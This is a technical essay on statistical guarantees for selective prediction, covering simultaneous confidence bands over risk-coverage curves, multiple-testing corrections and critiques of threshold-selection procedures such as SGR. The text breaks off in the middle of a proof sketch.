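# Simultaneous confidence bands for risk-coverage curves: guarantees that survive choosing the operating point afterwards

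## The risk-coverage curve and what a calibration sample can say about it

In selective prediction, a model declines some of its cases and passes them to a person. The model gives each answer a confidence score, and a person takes any case whose score falls below a set threshold. This is also known as selective classification or classification with a reject option. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) adapted the idea to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, when by their account it was about 60 years old. Current uses include a Pap smear classifier, described in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), and language models that check scientific claims. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) argue in *Knowing When Not to Answer* that a wrong conclusion about a scientific claim can do more harm than no conclusion.

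A stricter threshold usually reduces errors but leaves more work for people. The risk-coverage curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the error rate on the cases the model keeps against the share of cases it keeps. People typically estimate the curve from a limited number of labelled cases and then use it to choose a threshold. A simultaneous confidence band gives an upper bound on the error rate at each threshold, and with high probability all of these bounds hold at once. The guarantee therefore still applies when the user chooses the threshold after seeing the curve.

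*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a risk-coverage curve for a model answering 300 questions about videos. At the loosest threshold, the model answered 98.7% of the questions and got 23.6% of those answers wrong. At a stricter threshold, it answered 63.7% and got 9.4% of those wrong. At the strictest reported threshold, it answered 17.3% and got 1.9% of those wrong. That is one error in 52 answers, so one more mistake would have doubled the error rate.

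### Coverage, joint error rate and selective risk

Write S for the confidence score of a randomly drawn case and τ for the threshold. The model keeps the case when S ≥ τ and defers it otherwise. Three quantities then describe the system at τ:

- coverage, φ(τ) = P(S ≥ τ), the share of all cases the model keeps;
- the joint error rate, J(τ) = P(S ≥ τ and the answer is wrong), the share of all cases that are both kept and wrong;
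- selective risk, R(τ) = J(τ)/φ(τ) = P(the answer is wrong, given S ≥ τ), the error rate among the kept cases.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call J the "generalized risk" and prefer it for comparing methods across all thresholds. For a single threshold in use, they keep the selective risk R, because it is the figure to give a patient whose prediction the system has accepted. A hospital that wants to know how many undetected errors it produces per thousand patients would look at J. But J can be tiny because the model keeps almost nothing, so a guarantee about the quality of the kept answers has to concern R.

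Coverage counts every case equally, regardless of how useful an answer would be. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) give the example of a lung cancer model that makes predictions only for patients with clear outcomes, where radiologists need them least.

We don't know these probabilities exactly, but we can estimate them from a calibration sample of n labelled cases that were not used to train the model or its confidence score. Let m be the number of calibration cases with scores at or above τ, and k the number of wrong answers among them. The estimates are k/n for the joint error rate, k/m for selective risk and m/n for coverage, which is the only one that doesn't need labels.

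*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) defines the estimated curve as n points, one for each observed score. Without ties, coverage moves in steps of 1/n (*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, 2026). Ties make the steps coarser. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked models to state their confidence as a whole number and got about 20 distinct values on average, which leaves about 20 usable thresholds however large the sample. Shen also proves that any strictly increasing rescaling of the score leaves the attainable pairs of coverage and risk unchanged. Because only the ranking matters, a threshold is easier to identify by the coverage it gives than by its raw value.

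In a hypothetical example, a classifier has n = 1,000 calibration cases. Its operator fixed five thresholds beforehand, using scores from an earlier unlabelled batch to target coverages of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. For simplicity, we assume that the coverages in the calibration sample match those targets exactly.

| Coverage | Kept cases (m) | Errors among them (k) | Joint error rate (k/n) | Selective risk (k/m) |
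|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 400 | 6 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 600 | 14 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 800 | 36 | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% | 8.0% |

### Which way the curve can move

Raising the threshold can only remove cases, including errors, from the kept set, so neither φ nor J can rise. This holds for any score, even a useless one, and for the estimates as well as the true values.

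R is a ratio of two falling quantities and has no such guarantee. Suppose the threshold goes up from τ to τ′, and let r be the true error rate in the band of cases between the two. Then

R(τ) = [φ(τ′)·R(τ′) + (φ(τ) − φ(τ′))·r] / φ(τ).

So R(τ) is a weighted average of the risk among the retained cases and the risk in the discarded band. Discarding the band lowers selective risk if the band's risk is above R(τ) and raises it if the band's risk is below. In the invented sample, the error rate falls as confidence rises. The 200 least confident cases contain 44 errors (22%), the next 200 contain 22 (11%), and the rates in the remaining bands are 4%, 2.5% and 0.5%.

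R never rises if the error rate at a given score never increases with the score. A calibrated score, one whose values match the true chance of being correct, meets this condition, and *Odds Law* (2026) states the result for calibrated scores. If the score is unrelated to correctness, every band of scores has the same error rate and the curve is flat, as it is when deferring at random. In tests of language models as content moderators, *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-32B had a selective risk of 13.6% on a random half of the items and 4.4% on its most confident half. A highly accurate model can still have a nearly useless score. In Shen's study, Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of a set of school science questions correctly, yet a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 51% of the time.

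The error rate does sometimes rise as coverage falls. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) ran the small language model Phi-2 on the same kind of science questions and ranked its answers by their length-adjusted likelihood. The error rate was 46.6% at full coverage, 44.7% at 80% and 45.1% at 50%. The joint error rate, which cannot rise as coverage falls, went from 46.6% to about 36% and then 23%. The 0.4-point rise in the error rate could easily be noise, but changing the score had a much larger effect. When Phalod reranked the same answers by the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct, the error rate at 50% coverage dropped to 26.8%.

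In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that average accuracy improved as coverage fell on all five of their datasets. But on CelebA, where the task was to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst-served group steadily fell, by too much to attribute to noise. Within that group, the model was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident. On three other datasets, accuracy in the worst group moved in both directions. Part of their explanation is a theorem about margins, where a margin is the confidence score with a minus sign attached if the answer is wrong. For symmetric margin distributions that satisfy a mild shape condition, raising the threshold steadily improves accuracy if accuracy at full coverage is at least one half, and steadily reduces it otherwise.

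A guarantee at one threshold therefore does not extend to stricter ones. Without a further assumption about the score, a user who has shown that R is acceptable at 60% coverage cannot infer that it is acceptable at 40%. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, treats selective classification as a leading example of a problem where the usual monotonicity argument does not apply.

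### From an estimate to an upper bound

The user specifies the guarantee with two numbers. The risk budget α is the largest selective risk, or error rate among kept cases, that the user will accept. The failure probability δ is the chance, over the draw of the calibration sample, that a stated guarantee is false. Both are 5% in the running example, which makes them easy to confuse. A δ of 5% means that if many teams each drew their own sample and computed a bound at the same threshold, at most 5% of them, in the long run, would report a bound below the true risk. A team cannot tell from its own sample whether its bound is too low.

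Since R = J/φ, the budget R(τ) ≤ α can also be written as J(τ) ≤ α·φ(τ), and Angelopoulos bases a loss function on this form. Compared with deferring a case, a wrong answer raises the loss by 1 − α and a correct answer lowers it by α. At α = 5%, 19 correct kept answers offset one error.

A pointwise bound applies to one threshold τ, fixed before anyone sees the labels. It is a number U(τ), computed from the calibration sample, such that R(τ) ≤ U(τ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The threshold is certified if U(τ) ≤ α.

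The simplest such bound comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 for sums of bounded independent variables. With m kept cases and k errors it reads

U(τ) = k/m + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

The margin added to the estimate depends only on m and δ, which makes the formula easy to use but the margin wider than necessary. A yes-or-no outcome varies most when its probability is one half, and Hoeffding's margin has to be wide enough for that case even when the model errs on one kept case in a hundred.

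The second bound uses the binomial distribution directly. Statisticians call it the Clopper–Pearson or exact bound. For k < m it is the value b that solves

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. If all m kept cases are wrong, the bound is 1. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors when the true risk is b, so the bound is the largest risk under which a result this good would still have a 5% chance.

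At 40% coverage, for instance, the sample has 6 errors in 400 kept cases. If the true risk were 2%, six or fewer errors would occur in about three samples in ten, so 2% remains plausible. If the true risk were 5%, this would happen in fewer than one sample in 3,000. The probability of six or fewer errors falls to 5% when the true risk is 2.94%, so the bound is 2.94%. Geifman and El-Yaniv call this the tightest possible numerical bound in this setting, with Hoeffding's inequality as a looser approximation.

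The binomial distribution applies even though the number of kept cases is random. Dong and Shinnou (2026) give a short proof in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. At a fixed threshold, each calibration case is deferred, kept and right, or kept and wrong. In the notation used here, these outcomes have probabilities 1 − φ, φ(1 − R) and φR. Given that exactly m cases were kept, each of them is wrong with probability φR/φ = R, independently of the others, so the number of errors is binomial with m trials and success probability R. The bound therefore fails with probability at most δ for each possible m, and its overall failure probability, which is an average over m, is also at most δ.

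All of this assumes that calibration cases and future cases are independent draws from one population. Dong and Shinnou state a weaker condition, exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases leaves their joint distribution unchanged, but their proof requires independence. Exchangeable cases can still share a common influence, such as a faulty scanner that produced the whole sample, and then the error count varies more than a binomial count would. Treating several images from one patient as separate cases causes a similar problem. If the population changes after calibration, the bound applies only to the old population.

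With δ = 5%, the two formulas give these pointwise bounds for the invented classifier:

| Coverage | Estimated selective risk | Hoeffding bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 9.2% | 2.35% |
| 40% | 1.5% | 7.6% | 2.94% |
| 60% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 3.62% |
| 80% | 4.5% | 8.8% | 5.90% |
| 100% | 8.0% | 11.9% | 9.56% |

At a budget of 5%, Hoeffding's bound certifies none of the five thresholds, while the exact bound certifies three. The gap between the bounds is widest where errors are rare. With no errors, it takes 600 kept cases to bring Hoeffding's bound below 5%, but only 59 to bring the exact bound below it. Small samples are still weak evidence under either formula. The video model made one error in 52 answers, which gives an exact bound of about 8.8%, even if someone had fixed that threshold in advance.

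At 80% coverage, the estimate of 4.5% is within the budget but the bound of 5.90% is not, so an operator who relied on the estimate would have no assurance that the true risk is below 5%. Certifying that threshold at the same observed error rate would take more than 5,000 kept cases, because the margin must shrink to half a percentage point. Lowering δ is much less demanding. At 60% coverage, going from δ = 5% to the 0.1% that Geifman and El-Yaniv used in their experiments raises the exact bound from 3.62% to about 4.9%, which is still within the budget.

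An operator could therefore deploy the 60% threshold with a valid guarantee if they had committed to it before seeing any labels. The 5% failure probability is no longer guaranteed if they chose 60% after checking the last column for the largest coverage under budget, because pointwise bounds lose their guarantee once someone has scanned several thresholds, as *I-CALM* (2026) warns.

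## Why a bound for one threshold fails once the threshold is picked from the curve

A pointwise bound is too low when the calibration sample happens to contain too few errors above the threshold. For a threshold fixed in advance, this happens with probability at most δ. But an operator who scans the curve for bounds within the budget favors thresholds with low error counts, and a count can be low because the risk is low or because the sample happened to contain few errors. The operator can't distinguish these cases from the curve, and each extra threshold scanned is another chance to find a bound that is too low.

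The effect is easiest to see with a useless confidence score. Suppose that the true selective risk in the running example is a hair above 5% at every threshold, so that none of them deserves a certificate at a budget of 5%. The exact bound still comes out within budget whenever the sample contains few enough errors:

| Coverage | Kept cases | Errors to expect | Most errors that still pass | Chance of so few |
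|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 10 | 4 | 2.6% |
| 40% | 400 | 20 | 12 | 3.6% |
| 60% | 600 | 30 | 20 | 3.2% |
| 80% | 800 | 40 | 29 | 3.9% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 50 | 38 | 4.3% |

Each bound is valid on its own. Its chance of a false pass is below 5%, rather than exactly 5%, only because error counts are whole numbers. But an operator who accepts any threshold that passes makes a false claim if any of the five passes, which happens in about 9.7% of samples. The error estimates at the chosen threshold are also misleading, because a threshold at 40% coverage passes only if the sample error rate is 3% or less, when the true rate is 5%.

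### Between δ and Lδ

If each of L bounds fails with probability at most δ, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, and so at most min(1, Lδ). *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2025) gives this worst case for a closely related problem, choosing a cut-off on a predicted survival probability so that few of the selected cancer patients have an adverse event. The failure probability reaches Lδ only if no two bounds ever fail on the same sample. If the failures were independent, it would be 1 − (1 − δ)^L. For ten bounds with δ = 5%, independence gives about 40%, compared with 50% in the worst case.

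Error estimates at different thresholds on one curve are far from independent, because the kept sets are nested. The 400 cases kept at 40% coverage include all 200 kept at 20%, so if those 200 happen to contain few errors, the estimate for the larger set is lowered too. If every band of scores has the same error rate, the estimates from m₁ and m₂ kept cases (m₁ < m₂) have a correlation of √(m₁/m₂), which is 0.71 between 20% and 40% coverage and 0.89 between 80% and 100%. The five failure chances in the table add up to just under 18%. If the estimates were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 16.5%. With nesting it is 9.7%, still nearly twice the nominal 5%.

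The failure probability also depends on the true curve. Only thresholds whose true risk exceeds the budget can be falsely certified, so only those count towards L. If the true risks in the running example equalled the estimates, from 0.5% at the strictest threshold to 8% at the loosest, only the threshold at 100% coverage would be over budget, and the scan would not increase the failure probability. The scan increases it most when the true curve stays slightly above the budget over a long stretch, and the operator doesn't know in advance whether it does.

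### Repeated looks at accumulating data

Medical statisticians studied the same problem in clinical trials, where a team may test for a difference between two treatments every few months and stop once the result is significant. Each test uses all the patients so far, so the data sets are nested. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the effect of this repeated testing in 1969. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the chance of at least one significant result when the treatments are equally good, for equally spaced two-sided tests at the 5% level and a normally distributed outcome. The last column below shows the chance for the same number of independent tests.

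| Number of looks | Nested looks (Pocock) | Independent looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | nearly 100% |

The rate in the nested column grows slowly but approaches 100%, so a team that keeps testing forever is certain to find a difference eventually. Using a stricter level at each look prevents this. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts how McPherson explained to doctors in a two-page note that, for ten looks, a level of 1.07% at each one keeps the overall rate at 5%. Dividing 5% by ten would give a level of 0.5%, so ten nested looks need about the same correction as five independent ones.

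Pocock illustrates the correction with a trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma, analysed as if the team had planned five looks at the data. At the fifth look, tumours had responded in 34% of patients on one combination and 53% on the other. The difference would have been significant at the 5% level in a single test, but it was not significant at the 1.58% level needed with five looks. Pocock judged the result "interesting but inconclusive".

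For a risk-coverage curve, the calibration cases sorted from most to least confident correspond to patients in order of arrival, and each threshold corresponds to a look at the first m cases. The match is good when the error rate is about the same throughout the list and close to the budget, as in the useless-score example. Even then, Pocock's percentages do not transfer exactly, because they are for two-sided tests and an upper bound on risk is one-sided.

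With a useful score, the error rate rises down the list, and the number of kept cases no longer determines the correlation between the estimates at two thresholds. Let V be the sum of p(1 − p) over the kept cases, where p is a case's chance of being wrong. The correlation is then √(V₁/V₂), where V₁ belongs to the smaller set of kept cases. When errors are rare, V is close to the expected number of errors. The invented sample has 6 errors at 40% coverage and 14 at 60%, which gives an estimated correlation of about 0.65, compared with 0.82 from the case counts alone. A useful score therefore makes the estimates more nearly independent, so picking a threshold from the curve can inflate the bound's failure rate more. But a useful score also tends to make the curve steeper, which reduces the inflation because fewer thresholds have error rates just above the budget, so the net effect depends on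 the curve.

Repeated testing inflates the false-positive rate less when the outcomes are whole-number counts. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reproduces figures from the 1969 work for a test after every matched pair of subjects. After ten pairs, the chance of a false positive is 19.4% for a normally distributed outcome and 5.5% for a yes-or-no one. After 100 pairs, it is 37.4% and 22.7%. The first few yes-or-no tests cannot reach significance, because even if all of the first five pairs favour the same treatment, the two-sided p-value is 6.25%. For the same reason, very strict thresholds cannot produce a false certification, since the exact bound cannot certify a 5% budget on fewer than 59 kept cases.

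### A band that is true everywhere at once

Let T be a stated set of thresholds. A band U is simultaneously valid over T if

P( R(τ) ≤ U(τ) for every τ in T ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A pointwise bound gives this assurance only for each τ separately. It can fail on different samples at different thresholds, so a search may pick a threshold where the bound fails on the observed sample. With a simultaneous band, the probability of drawing a sample on which the band is too low anywhere in T is at most δ.

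This is enough to protect any later choice. Let τ̂ be a threshold that someone picks from T by any method at all.

1. If R(τ) ≤ U(τ) for every τ in T, then R(τ̂) ≤ U(τ̂), because τ̂ is one of those thresholds.
2. So R(τ̂) can exceed U(τ̂) only on samples where the band fails somewhere, and these have probability at most δ.

The proof does not depend on how the threshold is chosen, so the operator does not have to fix a selection rule in advance. They can look at the plot, weigh the cost of staff time and change their mind a month later. Two clinics can use different thresholds from the same band, and the chance that either bound is false is still at most δ. Sesia and Svetnik use this argument to choose the loosest cut-off whose simultaneous bound is within the budget. They call the same rule with pointwise bounds "heuristic", and in their experiments it did not reliably keep to the promised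 failure probability. They also warn that simultaneous bands are often overly conservative, so the screening rule selects fewer patients than it safely could.

As with a pointwise bound, δ is a share of all samples, not the chance that a given certificate is false. With the useless score above, every certificate is false whichever bound the operator uses, and a simultaneous band only ensures that at most 5% of samples produce a false certificate.

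### Choosing the budget or the score after looking

Operators also adjust the risk budget after seeing how much coverage it allows. In the running example, raising the budget from 5% to 6% lets the pointwise bounds certify 80% coverage instead of 60%, and an operator might well decide that 6% is acceptable. This would be harmless if they had committed to the threshold for 80% coverage beforehand, because the bound there does not depend on the budget. But a new budget usually means a new threshold, so changing the budget is another way of searching the curve.

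Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, study the same problem for prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers that contain the right one with a stated probability. An analyst with two classes might ask for 95%, find that most lists contain both classes, and settle for 80%. The usual guarantee then no longer applies, because it assumes the level was fixed independently of the data. Their guarantee holds for all levels at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the analyst can pick any level after seeing the results. A simultaneous band for selective risk gives the same freedom, because its formula does not contain α. The user still has to fix δ in advance, because neither band's guarantee covers someone who computes a band at δ = 5% and then switches to a tighter one at 10%.

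A band for one confidence score and model does not cover the curve of another score or model. The choice can make a large difference, as it did when Phalod reranked Phi-2's answers. But a team that compares ten scores on its calibration sample and keeps the best has searched ten curves. For its guarantee to hold, the team needs a band that covers every pair of score and threshold it might pick, or it must choose the score on other data.

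A guarantee is even harder to prove when the score is trained on the calibration labels, because the candidates are no longer a short list. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a language model judges whether another model's answers are correct and declines when it is unsure. A side experiment trained two confidence scores on the calibration set by five-fold cross-validation, so that each case was scored by a model not trained on that case. On questions from the HotpotQA benchmark, with an error budget of 10%, one of these scores raised coverage from 4% to 44%. According to the paper, the choice of score affects only coverage, not the risk guarantee. But each case's score still depends on the labels of other calibration cases, and the binomial argument requires a score fixed without any calibration labels. The observed error rates stayed within budget, which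 is encouraging but does not prove that the guarantee holds.

### What recent papers claim for their thresholds

Several papers from 2026 choose a threshold by scanning pointwise bounds, but they differ in what they claim for the result. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the plainest account in *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification*, which tests whether models that handle images and text can tell which of two objects is on the left. They compute the exact bound at every distinct score in the calibration sample and take the passing threshold with the most coverage, with α and δ both at 10%. Because they scan many thresholds with pointwise bounds, they claim no simultaneous guarantee and instead report results on held-out data. The average selective risk was below 10% in all eight combinations of dataset and model, but only 76% to 86%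 of the individual test splits met the target. The test sets were small enough for chance to explain some of the misses.

Badshah and colleagues search over pairs of thresholds, a much larger space. Their judge first relies on its own knowledge and, if its confidence is too low, searches the web and tries again, so the system has two thresholds. They choose from all pairs of observed scores, which can mean a million pairs for a calibration sample of 1,000. They prove that the exact bound holds for any fixed pair, and acknowledge in an appendix that certifying the selected pair requires a correction for the search over pairs. The main results omit this correction, on the grounds that error rates stayed within budget without it.

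That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the paper reports averages over 100 random splits. A guarantee with δ = 5% limits how often the risk exceeds the budget, and the average risk can be under the budget even when far more than 5% of splits are over it. Still, the loss of coverage is a reason to avoid the correction, which divides δ by the number of pairs. On one set of questions, with a budget of 20%, the correction cut coverage from 82% to 5%. According to the paper, the best valid method should come much closer to the uncorrected figure, since neighbouring pairs accept almost the same cases. This is the nesting argument again, but it is weaker with two thresholds, because when one goes up and the other goes down, the old and new sets of accepted cases may not be nested.

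Dong and Shinnou's theorem does not cover the procedure they implement. The theorem applies to K thresholds fixed before anyone sees the outcomes, each with a bound computed at δ/K, and its proof ends with the inclusion argument above. The implementation uses the full δ at every threshold. They justify this by saying that risk changes almost monotonically with the threshold and by appealing to fixed-sequence testing, in which the user tests thresholds in a preset order and stops at the first failure. But their printed algorithm doesn't stop at a failure. It goes through every observed score, from the most confident to the least, and returns the last one that passes, which makes it a free search with pointwise bounds. They also say that scanning the observed scores calls for an additional data split or a correction for simultaneous testing.

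## Bands over a finite list of thresholds

The simplest simultaneous band uses the union bound, or Bonferroni correction, which tightens each pointwise bound until the failure probabilities sum to at most δ. Building this band for a risk-coverage curve takes three steps.

1. Before seeing any calibration labels, write down K thresholds.
2. At each threshold, count the kept cases and the errors among them, and compute the exact binomial bound with δ/K in place of δ.
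3. Choose any threshold from the list, in any way.

Each of the K bounds fails with probability at most δ/K, so the probability that any of them fails is at most δ, whether or not the failures are independent. The bounds therefore form a simultaneous band over the list. *Graph-Based Nearest-Neighbor Search with Recall Guarantees Using Graph Spanners* (2026) uses this fact for a search method that accepts some queries and rejects others. In work on power grids, *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) relies on the third step to choose the cheapest of several certified thresholds after inspecting the labels.

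The table shows the exact bounds for the running example when its five thresholds belong to lists of different lengths, with δ = 5%.

| Coverage | Errors / kept cases | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 20 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 / 200 | 2.35% | 3.27% | 4.03% | 6.08% |
| 40% | 6 / 400 | 2.94% | 3.60% | 4.12% | 5.45% |
| 60% | 14 / 600 | 3.62% | 4.20% | 4.64% | 5.72% |
| 80% | 36 / 800 | 5.90% | 6.51% | 6.96% | 8.04% |
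| 100% | 80 / 1,000 | 9.56% | 10.22% | 10.70% | 11.83% |

With a list of five or twenty thresholds, the operator can still certify 20%, 40% and 60% coverage at a budget of 5%, and can now choose among them after seeing the results. The 60% threshold stays within budget for lists of up to 68 thresholds. With 1,000 thresholds, none of the five thresholds stays within budget.

Holm's method is slightly less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It sorts the tests from strongest to weakest evidence, compares the first with δ/K, the second with δ/(K − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. *ProxyGuard* (2026), which tests methods for releasing data, ran 5,000 trials with 20 candidates and three requirements for each. Separate tests at the 5% level approved an invalid candidate in 44.0% of trials, compared with 1.94% for Holm's method. But Holm's method gives pass-or-fail decisions at one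 budget, so the user must fix α in advance. MAPIE's software guide *Comparing FWER methods for risk control in binary classification* describes the plain Bonferroni correction as valid for any shape of risk curve but generally conservative.

### The price of a longer list

The cost of a longer list is easiest to calculate when the model makes no errors on the m kept cases. The exact bound b then solves (1 − b)^m = δ/K, so certifying a budget of α requires

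m ≥ ln(K/δ) / (−ln(1 − α)).

With α and δ both at 5%, that means 59 error-free cases for K = 1, 117 for K = 20 and 194 for K = 1,000. Doubling the number of thresholds adds 13 or 14 cases, however long the list is. Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(K/δ)/(2α²) cases, or 600, 1,199 and 1,981. With 1,000 thresholds and 1,000 calibration cases, Hoeffding's inequality could not certify a 5% budget even for a model that makes no errors.

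Both formulas depend on K only through its logarithm, but that dependence can still matter. In *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, Basu (2026) limited the joint error rate to 10% on a set of requests to digital assistants. Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound guaranteed 73.8% coverage, while ordered testing, which avoids dividing δ by K, guaranteed 94.0%.

The advantage of a finer list is that one of its thresholds is likely to lie closer to the best one. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyse this tradeoff for a related guarantee, which limits the average loss over calibration samples instead of the chance of exceeding a budget. Their rule picks a setting from a grid of candidates without correcting for the search. They prove that, with K candidates and n calibration cases, its average loss exceeds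 the target by at most an amount of order √(ln K/n), and that for some distributions the excess is of that order. For 1,000 calibration cases and losses between 0 and 1, their limit on the excess is 5.6 percentage points with 100 candidates and 6.1 with 200. One of their counterexamples assumes that losses at different candidates are independent, so the effect should be smaller for the nested kept sets of one risk-coverage curve.

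An auditor who instead wants to refute a vendor's claim needs no correction for the number of rules tested. In *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026) consider a vendor who claims that at least one rule on a published menu keeps enough cases within the risk budget. To refute the claim, the auditor must show that every rule fails. If the claim is true, some rule meets the standard, and the auditor can wrongly reject the claim only by wrongly rejecting that rule. Each test can therefore use the full δ. A large menu still requires more data, because there are more chances for a failing rule to look good on the audit sample.

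### Thresholds placed at observed scores

Many implementations skip the preset list and test every score that occurs in the calibration sample. This sets K = n and makes the thresholds random, but the binomial argument assumed a fixed threshold. The repair below is an original argument that uses a standard fact about ranked data.

If there are no ties, the calibration cases can be ranked from most to least confident. For a fixed number m, we condition on the score s of case m + 1, the first one outside the kept set. The m cases above it are independent draws from the part of the population that scores above s. Their error count is binomial with success probability P(wrong | S > s), so the exact bound is valid for a deployed model that keeps every future case scoring strictly above s. This holds for every value of s, and so it also holds on average over s. A union bound over the ranks then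 extends the guarantee to every threshold in the search.

Conditioning on all the scores would not work. The errors would still be independent, but each case would have its own error probability, and the average of these probabilities could differ from the population's selective risk.

Software usually sets the threshold at the score of case m, the least confident case it keeps. Given that score, the other m − 1 kept cases are independent draws from the population above the threshold, but case m is not, because its score is exactly the threshold. If cases at that score are wrong less often than the average kept case, counting case m makes the bound slightly too low. The operator can leave case m out of both the error count and the count of kept cases, or lower the threshold to just above the next lower score. In the running example, with K = 1,000, leaving out case m at 60% coverage when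 it is correct raises the bound from 5.72% to 5.73%.

An operator who wants to use observed scores as thresholds, but not all 1,000 in a sample, can fix their ranks in advance. Testing after every 50th case gives K = 20. Tied scores need a different approach because the rank of a tied case is arbitrary. If a model states its confidence as a whole percentage, as in Shen's study, there are only 101 possible thresholds, and the operator can list them all beforehand, however many appear in the sample.

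### Between the points of the list

The band so far covers only the listed thresholds. It can extend to the gaps between them because J and φ never rise as the threshold goes up. Let τ lie between two neighbours on the list, τ₁ < τ < τ₂. Then J(τ) ≤ J(τ₁) and φ(τ) ≥ φ(τ₂), so

R(τ) ≤ J(τ₁)/φ(τ₂) = R(τ₁) · φ(τ₁)/φ(τ₂).

Selective risk can rise between adjacent thresholds on the list, but only by a factor that depends on how much coverage changes between them. This holds however good or bad the score is.

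Suppose the operator in the running example lists 20 thresholds at coverages of 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%, and knows these coverages almost exactly from a large unlabelled batch. The bound at 60% coverage is 4.64%, so the bound for any threshold between 55% and 60% coverage is 4.64% × 60/55 = 5.06%, just over budget. A list in steps of 1% shrinks the factor to 60/59, but it raises K to 100 and the bound at 60% coverage to 5.11%. The bound between 59% and 60% coverage is then about 5.2%, so the finer list is slightly worse here.

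Without the unlabelled batch, the operator has to bound coverage from the same calibration sample. With 20 thresholds, using half of δ for upper bounds on J and half for lower bounds on φ gives about 5.8% for the same gap. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) also splits δ in half, between a band on the share of cases kept and Hoeffding bounds on a finite grid.

*The geometry of AI validation* (Fitas, 2026) applies the idea to systems that generate n candidate answers and return the one with the highest score. The reliability at n and at m candidates can differ by at most |ln(m/n)|/e, so bounds on a logarithmically spaced grid extend to every number of candidates in between. Logarithmic spacing also suits risk-coverage curves, because it keeps the coverage ratio φ(τ₁)/φ(τ₂) the same for every pair of neighboring thresholds. With a ratio of 1.05, a grid from 20% to 100% coverage needs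 34 thresholds.

### SGR and its smaller correction

The procedure that brought such guarantees to deep networks uses a much smaller correction than K = n. Geifman and El-Yaniv called it selection with guaranteed risk, or SGR. It looks for the loosest acceptable threshold by binary search:

1. Sort the n calibration cases by confidence and start at the middle score.
2. Compute the exact bound on the selective risk there, with δ/⌈log₂ n⌉ in place of δ. (The paper writes m for the sample size.)
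3. If the bound is below the budget, move halfway towards the loosest threshold still in play. Otherwise move halfway towards the strictest.
4. After ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, return the last threshold visited and its bound.

The printed algorithm returns that last threshold even if its bound is over budget, so the user has to check.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, with about 5,000 calibration images and δ = 0.1%. For a budget of 1%, they reported a bound of 0.99%. On a separate set of about 5,000 test images, the model kept 78.6% and got 0.92% of those wrong. But the reported bound does not match their formula. Their figures imply about 31 errors in 3,911 kept calibration cases, and solving their equation at δ/13 then gives a bound of about 1.5%. For the 5% budget, the same recalculation gives about 5.8%, not the reported 4.91%. The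 stated procedure would therefore have certified neither threshold, although the test error rates were within budget at both.

The proof also has a gap, because it applies the binomial bound at each step as if the threshold were fixed. The first threshold is always the middle score, but the second is at roughly 25% or 75% coverage, depending on whether the first bound passed, which depends on the labels. By its last step, the search could have reached almost any of the n scores. A union bound over every threshold it might visit would divide δ by about n, which is 5,000 here, instead of by 13.

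The three reviews that NIPS published with Geifman and El-Yaniv's paper do not mention this problem. One describes the procedure as a search with a Bonferroni correction. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies SGR to identifying molecules from mass spectra, restates the algorithm with the same division by ⌈log₂ n⌉.

The smaller correction is still enough in one important case, when the error rate at a given score never increases with the score, as with a calibrated score. The argument for this is original and has not been published. Under this assumption, the true curve crosses the budget at most once. A threshold is safe if its true risk is within budget.

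1. If the search rejects a safe threshold, it moves to stricter ones. These are all safe too, so it can no longer certify an unsafe threshold.
2. Up to its first false certificate, then, the search has passed every safe threshold it visited and failed every unsafe one.
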